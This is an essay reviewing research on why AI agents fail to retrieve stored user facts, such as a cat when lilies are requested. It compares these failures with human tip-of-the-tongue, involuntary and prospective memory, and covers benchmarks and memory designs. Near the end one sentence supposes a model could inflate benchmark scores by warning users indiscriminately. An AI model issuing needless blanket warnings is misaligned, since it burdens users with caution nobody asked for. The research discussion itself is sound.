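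Assessors wrote 150 of the descriptions under conditions much like Brown and McNeill's. They saw pictures of celebrities, landmarks and films. When they recognised the subject but couldn't recall its name, they wrote a description, then saw the Wikipedia article and confirmed that it was about what they had in mind. Another 172 descriptions came from a website where people ask for help identifying films, and language models wrote the remaining 300.

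These descriptions contain guesses, comparisons and false memories. One person asked about a "charlie chaplin sort of movie" with two people in a horse costume, which turned out to be *Another Fine Mess*, a Laurel and Hardy film. Another was looking for an actor who appears on a talk show, but not the show with Whoopi Goldberg. A keyword search would tend to favour articles about Chaplin and Goldberg, so these names are a little like the interlopers in human recall.

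A system could return a ranked list of up to 1,000 articles for each description. Arguello and colleagues report how often the target was on the list and the average of 1/rank, which is 1 for a target in first place, 1/2 for second place, and 0 if the target isn't listed. The share of targets in first place can't be higher than this average. The share of near misses, where the system listed the target but ranked something else first, is therefore at least the share of targets on the list minus the average.

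| System | Target on the list | Average of 1/rank | Near misses, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best entry | 90.5% | 0.626 | 27.9% |
| Better keyword baseline | 48.6% | 0.111 | 37.4% |
| Embedding baseline | 26.5% | 0.016 | 24.9% |

Near misses were common even for the best system, and a top-k cut would turn some of them into complete misses for an agent.

*SciToT* (Fris, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test for scientists who half-remember a paper, perhaps its topic and a chart with purple and green regions. It has 11,499 descriptions, written by language models, and 108,512 papers in five separate collections. A keyword search ranked the right paper first for 9.5% of descriptions and in the top 100 for 37.1%. A recent embedding model did so for 65.3% and 91.4%, and the best method, which used images of the pages, did so for 74.6% and 93.2%. Good embeddings can therefore often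 find an item from a vague description. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because models from the same family as the best performers also extracted the clues for the descriptions.

An assistant that can search repeatedly should do better than a single search. Kannappan, CH-Wang and colleagues tested AI assistants on 573 tip-of-the-tongue questions that required both searching and reasoning (*Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections*, 2025). People answered 98% correctly, while the best system in March 2025 answered about 56% correctly.

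In all these tests, the description is the system's only evidence that a target exists. Fris and colleagues examined 51 real requests for help in finding a paper. About three-quarters expressed uncertainty about some detail, and 30% mentioned earlier attempts to find the paper. But the people who wrote the requests knew that the paper existed, and they could reject the wrong ones.

### Similarity scores as a sense of nearness

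Search systems return similarity scores, which resemble a sense of nearness. An agent could treat a high score as a sign that it has found what it needs, and a low one as a reason to search again. But the scores can mislead when the query itself is the problem. In the invented lilies example, the three records returned for the direct question about the cat had an average cosine of 0.70. The three returned for the lily request had a higher average, 0.985, even though that search missed the cat.

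Koriat found the same kind of error in people. His students felt confident when many letters came to mind, even wrong ones, just as the scores are high when many records match the request, even if none is the one that matters. Questions that tend to bring wrong answers to mind are rare in daily life, so people can usually rely on their confidence. We don't know how rare requests like the one about lilies are for an agent that has kept records for years.

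It may also be hard to tell from a description alone whether a search will succeed. Tip-of-the-tongue requests on websites vary greatly in how long they take to solve, and *Unsupervised Memorability Modeling from Tip-of-the-Tongue Retrieval Queries* (2025) cites a finding that indicators computed before any search can't predict how long a request will take.

The model can read the results as well as their scores, and it may detect that they don't answer the question. If a search for the user's pets returns three records about furniture, the mismatch is a reason to try other words. This is like rejecting "sextet" because the definition doesn't fit. After the lily request, however, records about the dinner, the table and the tablecloths seem to be exactly what is needed, so the model has no reason to reject them.

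### An index that lists a record

An index is closer to the directory in Koriat's comparison. Suppose an agent's always-visible memory contains the line "pets: 1 record", while the record is in the external store. The model then has evidence that the record exists before it searches. If the search returns only records about furniture, the line is still visible, and the model can keep trying or open the records one by one.

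Koriat argued that people don't have a monitor that works independently of retrieval. But a designer can easily give one to an agent, and it would be useful for the reasons Hart gave. The car assistant in Google's example asked the driver for a preferred temperature because its search had found nothing. If a poorly worded query had missed an existing record, the driver would have had to state the preference again. With an accurate index of its stored records, the assistant could tell whether to ask the driver or search again.

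The index gives the model a known target and a reason to keep searching, but it contains little of the record's content and doesn't show how close a search has come. It can also be wrong. The model might miss a record about the cat if the system filed it under "visits to the vet", or search for a record that no longer exists if the system deleted it without updating the index.

### Knowledge that a model can't produce

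A model can also fail to recall a fact stored in its own weights. In one respect this is the closest match to a tip-of-the-tongue state, because the same system both stores the information and tries to recall it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model usually got it right when given the roughly 100 words leading up to it. They counted it as *known* if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly, two in each direction ("where did Oasis first play?" and "who first played at the Boardwalk?"). The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% without reasoning first.

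When Calderon and colleagues let the models reason before answering, the models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. The researchers compare this to a tip-of-the-tongue state, in which extra effort can bring back a word. However, they counted a fact as encoded after one success, and as not known if the model failed even one of four questions. So some of the facts counted as recall failures are ones the model can recall from one question but not from another, much as Tulving and Pearlstone's students could recall a word with one cue but not with another.

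Sok and colleagues borrowed the first-sound cue from research on people. They asked 16 open models factual questions. When a model answered wrongly, they gave it the first token of the right answer and let it continue. For answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. In tests on one family of models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy.

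The cue might only have helped the models guess. Someone told that an Olympic host city starts with "P" can say "Paris" without knowing the answer. To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared the right start with a wrong one that suited the same type of question and that the model had found about equally likely. Four models continued the right start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that the models often knew something about the answer beyond what the cue gave away, though the effect is modest.

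Finding the right start without help was much harder. With one model, Sok and colleagues tried 36 possible first characters for each question. At least one led to a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, but the model was usually more confident in its own wrong start. This resembles blocking in people, but the mechanism is clearer. Each token a model generates becomes part of its input, so the first token of a wrong answer affects everything that follows.

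### Whether a model can tell what it will recall

To be in something like the human state, a model should also have some indication of whether it knows the answer. Sok and colleagues found one in the probabilities that a model assigns to possible first tokens. When a model spreads the probability over many tokens, its answer is more likely to be wrong. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one has the more spread-out probabilities between about 60% and 85% of the time, depending on the model and the test. The first-token probabilities also help to predict which errors a cue will correct. The cue fixed about two-thirds of errors when the right first token had ranked second to fifth, but under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand.

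The first of these results resembles Hart's, since a signal available before the answer predicts whether the answer will be right. But the researchers calculated this signal from the model's probabilities, and they didn't test whether the model could report it or use it to decide when to keep trying. In Calderon and colleagues' experiment, the researchers decided when the models would reason, whereas a person keeps searching because the word feels close. An agent's software could use the signal from the first study, for example by starting a search whenever the model is uncertain about the first token.

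Such a rule would probably not help with the lilies. A model given only the user's request can be quite certain how to answer, because it has plenty of information about flowers and centrepieces. It would be uncertain if asked whether the user had a cat, but the request doesn't raise that question.

The table compares the three candidates with the human state.

| | Known target | Partial content | Sense of nearness | Continued search |
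| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person in the state | Usually, though about a third of Brown and McNeill's cases were unconfirmed | Often a first letter or similar words | Yes, but wrong fragments can cause it | Yes |
| Query that returns neighbours | Only if the request implies one | Only what the neighbours happen to share with it | Similarity scores, which can mislead | If the model can search again and sees a reason to |
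| Index entry | Yes, if the index is accurate | A title or topic | No | The entry gives a reason |
| Fact in the model's weights | Researchers can show it with cues | Sometimes the right start is among the model's options | Uncertainty about the first token | If the model reasons or tries again |

### No attempt, no feeling

A good design could combine an index, a model that reads its search results critically, and permission to search several times. An agent with these features would behave much like a person trying to recall a word, but the features help only if the agent has started a search.

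The human feeling also depends on an attempt to remember. Brown and McNeill's students had heard a definition, and the TREC assessors had seen a picture. According to Koriat, the feeling arises from what comes to mind during the attempt, so without an attempt, nothing causes it. In Hart's account, a person consults the monitor about a particular item only after something has raised the question of that item. Neither account predicts that someone choosing flowers will feel that they have forgotten about a cat.

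Even when people try to remember something, not feeling that they know it is weak evidence that it isn't in memory. Koriat mentions people who said they didn't know a word and then recalled it. But someone in a tip-of-the-tongue state at least knows that something is missing and has a reason to keep trying. An agent that answers the question about lilies without searching has no failed search to react to, and unless something in its context window already mentions pets, it has no sign that there is a record to look for.

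## Experiments on memories that no query reaches

An agent that recommends lilies to a cat owner may not have searched its memory, or its search may have missed the record of the cat. The difference matters to a developer because better instructions might make the agent search more often, but more searching won't help if every query is about flowers.

### Agents that don't search

Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, asked a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 to add a feature to Apache Camel, a large open-source project. Saha had put four relevant notes in the agent's memory store, on things like where to find a piece of code. The agent had working tools for reading the store and instructions that recommended using them, but it never did in 114 turns. In two other runs, the surrounding software inserted an index of three of the notes at the start. One of those agents opened all three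 immediately, and the other ran a memory search about 17 seconds into the task.

The first agent may not have made a mistake, since it finished the job and passed every test, as did the agents in all of Saha's other graded runs. The two agents with an index took fewer turns (95 and 102), but Saha warns that there were too few runs to conclude anything about speed. To count a missing search as an error, researchers have to show that the agent needed the search, which is hard when the agent can find the same information elsewhere.

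In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) gave models from the GPT-5 family a context window too short for a trip-planning conversation, so that they would need a memory store. The models recalled none of the five facts they needed without a store, and between 3.6 and 4.8 on average with one. They saved up to 17 items in a run but read the store only once, when the user asked for the facts. That search returned eight items, and every fact the models missed was in the store but not among those eight.

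Larger samples come from tests of *skills*, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of task. According to *Skill Roulette* (2026), an agent first reads a skill's name and description, then decides whether to load the rest. This should be easier than searching a memory store without seeing what it contains, because the names and descriptions serve as an index.

Agents vary widely in how often they open a relevant skill. In January 2026 the web development company Vercel tested an agent on its Next.js framework, and the agent never invoked the relevant skill in 56% of cases (*AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*). In *SkillsBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 opened a relevant skill in 99.2% of trials when it ran in OpenAI's Codex and 92.0% in another program, OpenHands. Kimi K2.6 did so in 57.9% of trials. The models in *Learning by Doing* (2026), which include Claude Haiku 5.5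 and GPT-6 Luna, read a skill in 93% to 100% of episodes. Newer models therefore seem much less likely to ignore a skill whose description they can see, though the studies used different tasks.

Agents may read skills often on average but inconsistently across repetitions of the same task. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) repeated each task five times. In investment banking and law, agents read a workflow skill all five times on only 28–47% of tasks.

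As with Saha's agent, skipping the stored text doesn't always hurt performance. Kimi K2.6 solved 54.0% of all its *SkillsBench* trials and 57.3% of those in which it opened a skill, which implies that it solved about half of the trials in which it didn't. In *mimeo* (2026), agents opened profiles of well-known AI researchers in only 5 of 16 runs, yet their work covered the required points about as well as when the profile was always visible. A description of one researcher's scientific agenda doesn't look relevant to a code review, and it may not have been useful for one.

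### What makes an agent search

An agent doesn't have to decide whether to look up information that is already in its context. When Vercel put a compressed index of its documentation in a file that the agent always reads, the agent passed every test. With the best setup using skills, it passed 79%, according to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*.

Instructing the model to look for relevant memories without being asked also helps. The memory system in *MemCog* (2026) includes a protocol with this instruction. Removing the protocol cut the system's score for bringing up the right memories from 59.5% to 44.9%, although the store was still organised in the same way.

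Some researchers have trained models to search when they should. *Search Wisely* (2025) reports that training reduced *under-search*, the failure to seek outside knowledge when it is necessary, by 7.33% in a small model. In *MetaRAG* (2026), a judge read each agent's search history and decided whether the agent had answered too soon. Training lowered the rate of early answers from 35.6% to 30.1% of questions. These questions openly ask for facts, unlike the request about lilies.

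An agent can also decide to fetch something and then not do it. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) describes a cruise-control task in which the model GLM-5 planned to load three skills, loaded one, and failed. Agents chose skills more reliably when that was their only task, even when they could see the whole library. This resembles the TriggerBench result that models forget an earlier constraint while working on something else.

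Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, tested whether models can judge from a summary of a store that outdated information could spoil the answer to a question. If a user plans a hike and then cancels it, for example, an agent that retrieves only the plan will give a wrong answer, so it would help to know beforehand that the store contains something out of date. The summary gave labels such as "hiking_preference" and counts of current and outdated records, but none of the contents. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, five models scored between 0.76 and 0.85. A simple comparison of the question's embedding with the labels scored 0.77.

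Real memory systems wrote poorer summaries. In a related test, replacing an accurate summary with one system's own labels lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 0.82 to 0.71. Mullick and Tüzün didn't test whether a better judgement leads to a better search. Their questions were also on the same topics as the labels, whereas a model that reads "pets: 1 record" still has to think of the fact that lilies are poisonous to cats.

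### How InMind separates the failures

Li and colleagues built InMind, the benchmark that supplied the lily question, to find out why an agent fails to apply something it has been told. The agent may never have stored the fact, the model may lack the knowledge that links the fact to the request, or the fact may be stored but never reach the model. Each of the 125 tasks has a personal fact, a direct question about it, and an indirect request whose answer should change because of the fact.

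In one task, the fact is "I have a tree nut allergy." The direct question asks about the allergy. The indirect request is for a macaron recipe, and the bridging knowledge is that macarons normally contain almond flour. In another task, a parent of a two-year-old asks how to make corn kernels taste good, but whole kernels can choke a toddler. In a third, someone who has just accepted a job at Google asks whether to buy Apple shares, but owning a competitor's shares may create a conflict of interest.

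Li and colleagues had language models write 1,000 candidate tasks based on passages from public sources, such as food safety guidance and immigration rules. They discarded 700 because a keyword or embedding comparison easily matched the fact to the request. Further checks, including expert review, left 113, and the team added 12 written by experts.

Li and colleagues then inserted each fact at the end of the ninth session in a 47-session conversation and let the memory system process the remaining 38 sessions before testing it. GPT-5-mini wrote all the answers. As a control, it also answered the indirect requests with only the exchange containing the fact in its context, so no retrieval was needed.

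### The macaron request

When the user's tree-nut allergy was in its context window, GPT-5-mini warned that classic macarons were unsafe for them and offered a nut-free meringue recipe. With a memory system called xMemory, the same model answered well when asked directly about the allergy, recalling that the user had developed hives after eating trail mix. But when the user asked for macarons, it gave a recipe with 110 grams of almond flour and no warning.

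The recipe was still personalised, with a mango filling to suit what the model called the user's "mango obsession". The search had apparently found a memory about desserts, much as the search in the lily example found the tablecloths. The user would have had good reason to think that the assistant was using its memory.

The overall results follow the same pattern. The table shows the versions that use the larger of two embedding models, except for keyword search, which doesn't use an embedding model.

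| What supplied the fact | Direct question answered | Fact in context for indirect request | Fact applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers, in the control | Not tested | 100% | 84.0% |
| Keyword search | 53.6% | 3.2% | 9.6% |
| Embedding search | 97.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| MemoryOS | 96.8% | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| A-Mem | 100.0% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| xMemory | 91.2% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| A-RAG, which searches repeatedly | 93.6% | 11.2% | 7.2% |

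Direct recall reached 100%, so at least the best systems had stored the facts. The control shows that the model usually had the bridging knowledge, which leaves retrieval as the remaining explanation for the failures. The fact reached the context window for only 0.8% to 12.0% of indirect requests across every search method and both embedding models. The larger embedding model, which represents each text with eight times as many numbers, improved that rate for all six memory systems, but only by a few percentage points.

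GPT-5-mini also judged the answers, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. Under their rules, an answer should get credit only if the fact was in the context *and* the answer applied it. The last column should therefore never be higher than the one before it, but for simple embedding search the last column is 16.0% and the one before it is 6.4%. An expert checked 100 of these judgements and found 15 that were wrong, all of them too generous. The judge tended to accept warnings that the model gave from general knowledge, without having seen the user's fact. The true scores for retrieval are therefore probably lower than those in the table.

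But a general warning can still protect someone. Li and colleagues had the answers judged again, only on whether they contained the right advice. The control scored 85.6%, and the retrieval methods scored between 18.4% and 29.6%. The difference is somewhat smaller by this measure but still far too large for errors by the judge to explain.

### The query that would work

Li and colleagues trace the failure to an assumption they call the retrieval hypothesis, that any memory needed to answer a request can be found by a relevance score computed from the request. In their notation, slightly simplified, the usual design is

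answer = LLM(q, Retrieve(M, q))

where q is the request and M is everything in the store. They admit that the hypothesis is trivially true if Retrieve can run a full language model on every record, so they apply it only to the cheap similarity scores that deployed systems use.

*Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, shows how little those scores helped. For each InMind request, the team ranked 241 exchanges, one of which contained the needed fact. A small embedding model put that exchange in the top ten for at most 8.8% of requests, compared with 4.1% (10/241) for picking ten at random. When a user with high blood pressure asked about cold medicine, the embedding model ranked the relevant exchange 54th, and keyword search ranked it 178th.

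A-RAG wrote its own queries. It could search by keyword or by meaning and read passages, over up to fifteen rounds. It applied the fact in 4.8% of tasks with the smaller embedding model and 7.2% with the larger one, no better than a single search.

Li and colleagues explain this as a circular problem, in which the agent has to guess a fact in order to find it. Even a sensible query such as "what about this user could make lilies dangerous?" finds nothing, because no record resembles it. "Does the user keep a cat?" would work because it is worded like the record. To write that query, though, the agent has to remember that lilies poison cats and then pick cats from everything lilies might endanger, including birds, toddlers and housemates with allergies.

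*Jetriever* adds that a user's store is finite, while the possible associations are endless. Someone thinking of getting a cat might need a reminder about lilies in the living room, an allergy, a clause in a lease, frequent travel or another pet. An agent could search for all of these and still miss the relevant memory.

The agent does have to think of something before it searches, but its guess can be less specific than the argument implies. A search for the user's pets would probably find the cat. A cautious agent could search for food allergies before giving any recipe, without knowing what macarons contain, and that habit would cover many requests. The case of the Apple shares is harder, because few people would think to check where the user works. The search is less circular when an ordinary precaution leads to the right kind of fact.

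A-RAG's answer to the macaron request supports this. Its searches hadn't found the allergy, but it told the user that macarons contain almonds and eggs, and offered to adjust the recipe if the user mentioned any allergies. The model had identified allergies as relevant, but raised them with the user instead of searching the store for them. Since A-RAG answered 97.6% of direct questions in that version, such a search would very likely have found the allergy.

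The experiment by Li and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that repeated searching can't rescue an agent whose queries all start from the same request. A-RAG used GPT-5-mini and a standard prompt for answering questions, and nothing indicates that the prompt told it to consider what might make its advice unsafe for the user. They also don't report which queries A-RAG sent, so we can't tell how often it tried a reasonable precautionary search that failed and how often it searched only for recipes.

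However, follow-up searches often stay close to the first one. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), agents looked for papers that had inspired a piece of research, which are often on a different subject. About half of the target papers did not come up in any search. Of those that did, about two-thirds appeared in the first search, which used the original wording.

### Whether stronger models guess better

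GPT-5-mini was far from the strongest model available even when InMind came out in July 2026, and a stronger one might think of more hazards before searching. No one seems to have published a test of how often a range of searching agents guess the fact in the InMind tasks, so the existing evidence is indirect.

With the smaller embedding model, simple search put the fact in context in only one of the 125 tasks, but 21.6% of the answers still contained the right advice. So GPT-5-mini thought of the relevant danger from the request alone about a fifth of the time. This estimate is rough and may be slightly high, since an expert found the judge too generous in 8 of 100 cases. If the model had searched for the danger each time it thought of one, it might have done better than any retrieval method in the table. Li and colleagues' control suggests a ceiling of around 84% for this model, because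 it couldn't always apply the fact even when the fact was in context.

*Jetriever* compares models on a job that is easier than searching, because the model is shown the stored fact and doesn't have to come up with it. On 20 InMind tasks, each model read the request alongside one stored exchange at a time and judged whether the exchange was useful. Qwen3.5-9B ranked the right exchange in the top 50 in 18 tasks, compared with 6 for a much smaller language encoder. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 also did worse than the 9-billion-parameter one. Bigger models were therefore better at recognising that a fact mattered.

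Jetriever itself uses a specially trained model to score every stored exchange in this way. This increased how often GPT-5-mini applied the fact, to 76.0% of requests. Jetriever avoids the circularity because it doesn't need a written query.

Stronger models also seem more willing to search. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tested whether agents could find the item in a large workspace that a person was referring to. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered without using any tool far more often than the other models, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 always used at least one. Together with the high rates at which late-2026 models open skills, this makes it likely that a current model would beat A-RAG's 7.2%, especially if its instructions told it to check for risks to the user, though nobody knows by how much. A higher score would be less impressive if the model achieved it by warning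 users indiscriminately, and InMind wouldn't detect that because it has no tasks in which a warning is out of place.

### A profile that is always visible

Li and colleagues tested their diagnosis by removing the search. After every session, GPT-5-mini rewrote a single text file about the user, which could have at most 200 lines. The whole file was then part of the model's instructions whenever it answered:

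answer = LLM(q, s)

Here s is the file, which exists before the request arrives and doesn't depend on it. With this profile, the model answered 98.4% of direct questions and applied the fact in 68.8% of indirect requests. With search, it applied the fact in at most 16.0% of indirect requests.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, as Li and colleagues point out, because the profile also differed from the other systems in its format and in the model that maintained it. The instructions for writing the profile also suited the test well. They told GPT-5-mini to keep facts that would change its advice, or that would upset or harm the user if forgotten, and almost every fact in InMind is of that kind. The result still shows that a model can make most of these connections when the fact is already in its context.

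It also shows that other text around the fact can lower the score. If the profile contained the fact in 98.4% of cases, and the model used it as often as in the control, we would expect a score of about 0.984 × 84.0% = 82.7%. The actual score was 14 points lower. Presumably the model sometimes overlooked one relevant line among many, as models do in longer dialogues.

A visible profile helps only if it contains the needed fact. MemoryOS also includes a user profile in its context every time it answers, but that context contained the needed fact for only 7.2% of indirect requests. Forty-seven sessions are also a short history for an assistant, so a 200-line limit would exclude much more after several years.

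### How common the failure is

InMind shows that the failure exists and can be severe, but it can't show how often it happens. Li and colleagues chose tasks in which the fact and the request had low similarity, so a low retrieval rate is partly a result of the selection. They had told the models that wrote the candidate tasks to avoid shared content words, and still discarded 70% of the candidates as obvious matches. This suggests that related facts and requests often resemble each other, although a fact similar enough to its request for the task to be discarded might still not rank in the top few results of a real search. The tasks also lean towards health and safety, where wrong answers are easy to identify.

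Results from an earlier benchmark suggest that the model reading the text causes more of the failures. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts short exchanges into long dialogues and later adds a question that depends on them without resembling them. For example, a user says they want to avoid distractions before an important exam, and much later asks whether to start a new TV series. Models given the entire dialogue answered 9.57–26.06% of such questions suitably. GPT-4o scored 21.05% with the full dialogue, 12.29–15.55% with embedding search, and 14.90–17.20% with three memory systems.

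Giving GPT-4o the full dialogue in LoCoMo-Plus instead of search results raised its score by 4 to 9 points, whereas the control in InMind beat the best search by 68. The InMind control shows the model one exchange, while in LoCoMo-Plus the model must find the relevant exchange among hundreds of others. InMind's memories also affect the answer more clearly. A tree-nut allergy changes the answer about macarons, but someone in LoCoMo-Plus who is studying for an exam might reasonably watch an episode in the evening, and a model that says so without mentioning the exam gets no credit.

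Search also finds some kinds of link more reliably than others. *Madeleine* (2026) sorts earlier remarks into types that LoCoMo-Plus also uses. Two embedding models left 10.9% and 12.9% of remarks about causes out of the top ten results, compared with 33% to 43% of remarks about a person's goals and values. In one case, a man takes salsa lessons for a cousin's wedding and a month later gets everyone dancing at an office party. One of the models ranked the remark about the lessons 39th.

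Needed memories also fail to reach the model in more ordinary tasks. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), where agents have to fill in the details of a tool call from memory, the most common type of error was failing to find the record in search, even for the strongest systems. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) examined 100 failed replies from a system that plays characters in long conversations. In 36 of them, the needed memory had not reached the model. In the other 64, the model had the memory but didn't use it properly.

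*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to show that search works well even when a request never mentions the rule it depends on. In one scenario, a user remarks in passing that every public-facing part of a web service must limit how often people can call it, and later asks for a password-reset feature. The paper's own memory system retrieved the text containing the rule in all 20 scenarios, but the finished work followed the rule in only 35% of them.

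However, each history had just ten sessions, and the system retrieved ten blocks of text, usually about one per session, so it could hardly have missed the rule. When the same study added sessions on topics close to the rule, the best system's success rate fell from 83.3% to 42.9%. Liu and colleagues don't report how much of that drop came from search, but the drop is a reason to expect more trouble for an agent whose memory store has filled up over years of work for the same person.

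## Recall without a search, in people and in agents

People remember some things without searching for them. Berntsen's *Involuntary Autobiographical Memories* describes a woman who was on hold with her university's administration when a childhood scene came back to her. She and her sister had raced to answer the family's first telephone, and the sister, who got there first, was so out of breath that she gave the wrong girl's name. The woman had been holding the receiver for a long time and hadn't been trying to remember anything.

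Berntsen defines *involuntary* memories as those that come to mind without any conscious attempt at retrieval. Deliberate recall, at least in psychologists' models from the 1970s, works much like an agent's search. In Norman and Bobrow's version, a person describes what they are looking for, finds records that match the description, and then checks them. Berntsen thinks a memory that worked only this way would be hopelessly laborious, and that involuntary recall is a basic way of remembering.

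### How often it happens

Estimates of how often people have involuntary memories vary widely. In the diary studies Berntsen cites, most people have several a day. When 48 Danish undergraduates spent a day counting their memories with a mechanical counter, they logged about three times as many involuntary memories as voluntary ones. The highest figure, about one a minute, comes from *The frequency and cueing mechanisms of involuntary autobiographical memories while driving*, whose first author recorded 674 memories aloud over 20 drives of 30 to 40 minutes each on a familiar route.

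Diaries miss some involuntary memories. In *Should Participants be Left to their Own Devices?*, Laughland and Kvavilashvili (2018) had 60 people keep a diary for a week, on paper or on their phones, and both groups estimated that they had recorded a little under 70% of their involuntary memories. People who kept a diary for only one day recorded more than others did on the first day of a week-long diary, perhaps because they didn't have six more days to record. But adding the missing memories, roughly 30% of the total, would still leave the count at several a day, far below one a minute.

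Expectation probably accounts for some of the rest. Vannucci, Batool and colleagues (2014), in *Modifying the Frequency and Characteristics of Involuntary Autobiographical Memories*, found that people reported more involuntary memories when they knew the study was about such memories. In Barzykowski and Niedźwieńska (2016), *The Effects of Instruction on the Frequency and Characteristics*, people told to record only memories reported more of them than people told to record any thoughts. They also rated their memories as more goal-oriented, so some may not have been entirely involuntary. The driver was an extreme case, a researcher watching for the memories being counted. Involuntary recall is clearly common, but nobody has a reliable figure for its frequency.

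### What sets it off

People can identify a cue for most of their involuntary memories, often something in their surroundings. In *The dynamics of memory retrieval for internal mentation*, people went for a walk and later reported what had prompted their thoughts. The environment triggered more of their involuntary thoughts than bodily sensations or earlier thoughts did. *Involuntary Autobiographical Memories in Schizophrenia*, which compared patients with healthy people, found that places and people triggered more memories than words did. The driver's memories came more often from one-off sights than from fixed features of the route, and one memory frequently led to another.

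*Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form* describes the usual laboratory method for studying involuntary memories. People do a dull task, watching for a rare pattern of vertical lines, while irrelevant phrases such as "birthday party" appear on the screen, and they write down any thoughts or memories that come to mind. Vannucci, Pelagatti and colleagues (2014), in *Why are we not flooded by involuntary autobiographical memories?*, varied the number of phrases and found that people had fewer memories when they saw more phrases. In experiments by Barzykowski, Ilczuk and Kvavilashvili (2026), in *The role of working memory in the occurrence of involuntary thoughts*, a demanding extra task made people notice fewer of the phrases, and noticing fewer phrases was associated with having fewer memories.

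Involuntary recall has something like a query: whatever the person is seeing, hearing or thinking. The person doesn't choose it or decide to use it, and it changes constantly. A cat owner choosing flowers at the kitchen table may see the cat, its bowl, or scratches on the chair. An agent that receives a typed question about lilies has none of these cues.

Still, people don't always get a reminder when they need one. The Danish students' involuntary memories had less to do with solving problems than their voluntary ones did, and more to do with daydreaming and boredom. Berntsen argues that involuntary memories are useful because they keep people aware of their past and future with little mental effort. That may be right, but memories can be useful in general and still not come to mind when someone needs them.

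### Remembering to do something later

Prospective memory, which TriggerBench tests in models, is a better match for the agent's problem because it requires remembering something at a particular moment. That moment may be a time, such as nine o'clock for taking a pill, or an event, such as running into a colleague one has a message for.

The psychologists Mark McDaniel and Gilles Einstein proposed in 2000 that people remember to act on an intention in two ways. Sometimes the cue for the action brings the intention to mind by itself. At other times people have to *monitor*, keeping the intention in mind and checking for the cue, which takes attention away from whatever else they are doing. They need to monitor mainly when their current activity doesn't make them process the features of the cue that matter to the intention.

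Suppose someone is sorting words into categories and has to press a key when they see "tortoise". Sorting already requires them to think about each word's meaning, so the word is likely to remind them to press the key. If they instead have to press the key for any word containing the syllable "tor", they have to check every word, because sorting doesn't draw their attention to syllables. This checking usually slows their sorting.

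The lily request is more like the syllable, because an automatic search processes its general topic and not the danger to cats. An agent could compensate by monitoring, for example by checking before every answer whether the user might come to harm. Several recent designs are instead meant to bring up the right record without monitoring.

### Writing the cue in advance

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProMemAgent*, built an assistant that follows the user's day through wearable and mobile devices. It is meant for needs that nobody puts into words, as when someone runs out of oat milk and later passes a grocery store. It works as follows:

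1. Software turns video, speech and phone notifications into a written description of each event.
2. When the system stores an event, a language model extracts facts from it. For each fact, the model writes cues describing future situations in which the fact could be useful, and any times at which it could matter.
3. If a later event changes an earlier fact (the user buys the milk), the system links the two. Xu and colleagues modelled this on a finding about people, that a finished intention stops coming to mind when its cue appears.
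4. At each new moment, the system compares a description of the current scene with the stored cues as well as with the stored events.
5. It passes ten past events to a second model, which decides whether to say anything. Two of the ten resemble the scene itself, and eight come from the cues.

For the cues that describe situations, a past event's score is that of its best cue:

score(event) = the highest cos(current scene, cue), over all cues written for that event

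Times work differently. A cue for Friday morning simply takes effect on Friday morning, whatever is happening.

To test the system, Xu and colleagues wrote 250 scenarios and made four 200-event timelines from each. In one timeline, the assistant should help at the end. In the others it should stay silent, because there is no opportunity to act, the user has already dealt with the matter, or the need never arose. ProMemAgent retrieved the event in which a need arose 81.3% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the best alternative, which also writes triggers for future use, and 21.1% for plain embedding search. Without the cues describing future situations, ProMemAgent's rate fell to 47.2%, so the cues account for much of its advantage.

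ProMemAgent's overall F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken reminders, was 75.2, compared with 65.5 for GPT-5.4 when it read the entire history. ProMemAgent had an advantage in this comparison, because Xu and colleagues had trained its small decision model on other scenarios from the same benchmark. The training didn't affect the retrieval step, though, and ProMemAgent still scored 74.0 on categories they had left out of training.

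Written cues don't replace ordinary search. On direct questions about past events, the system had the right event among its ten results 98.1% of the time, but only 70.0% when it relied on the cues alone. The surroundings also mattered, much as they do for people. In a version of the test with real video and audio, removing the video lowered the F1 score by 20.0 points, and removing the audio lowered it by 4.9.

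### Ranking by what the user has promised

Groff (2026), in *Memory That Looks Forward*, wanted a similar effect without running a language model for every query. The system keeps a ledger of open commitments, each with a date or a condition, such as "when the vendor quote arrives, reconcile it against the June estimate". Each commitment has links to the records it concerns. When its date arrives or its condition matches the current message, those records move up the ranking:

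score = cosine × (1 + W × b)

Here b is 1 for a record linked to a commitment that is now due and still open, and 0 otherwise. W is normally 0.3. Groff had tried adding a bonus instead of multiplying, but then important records turned up in unrelated searches.

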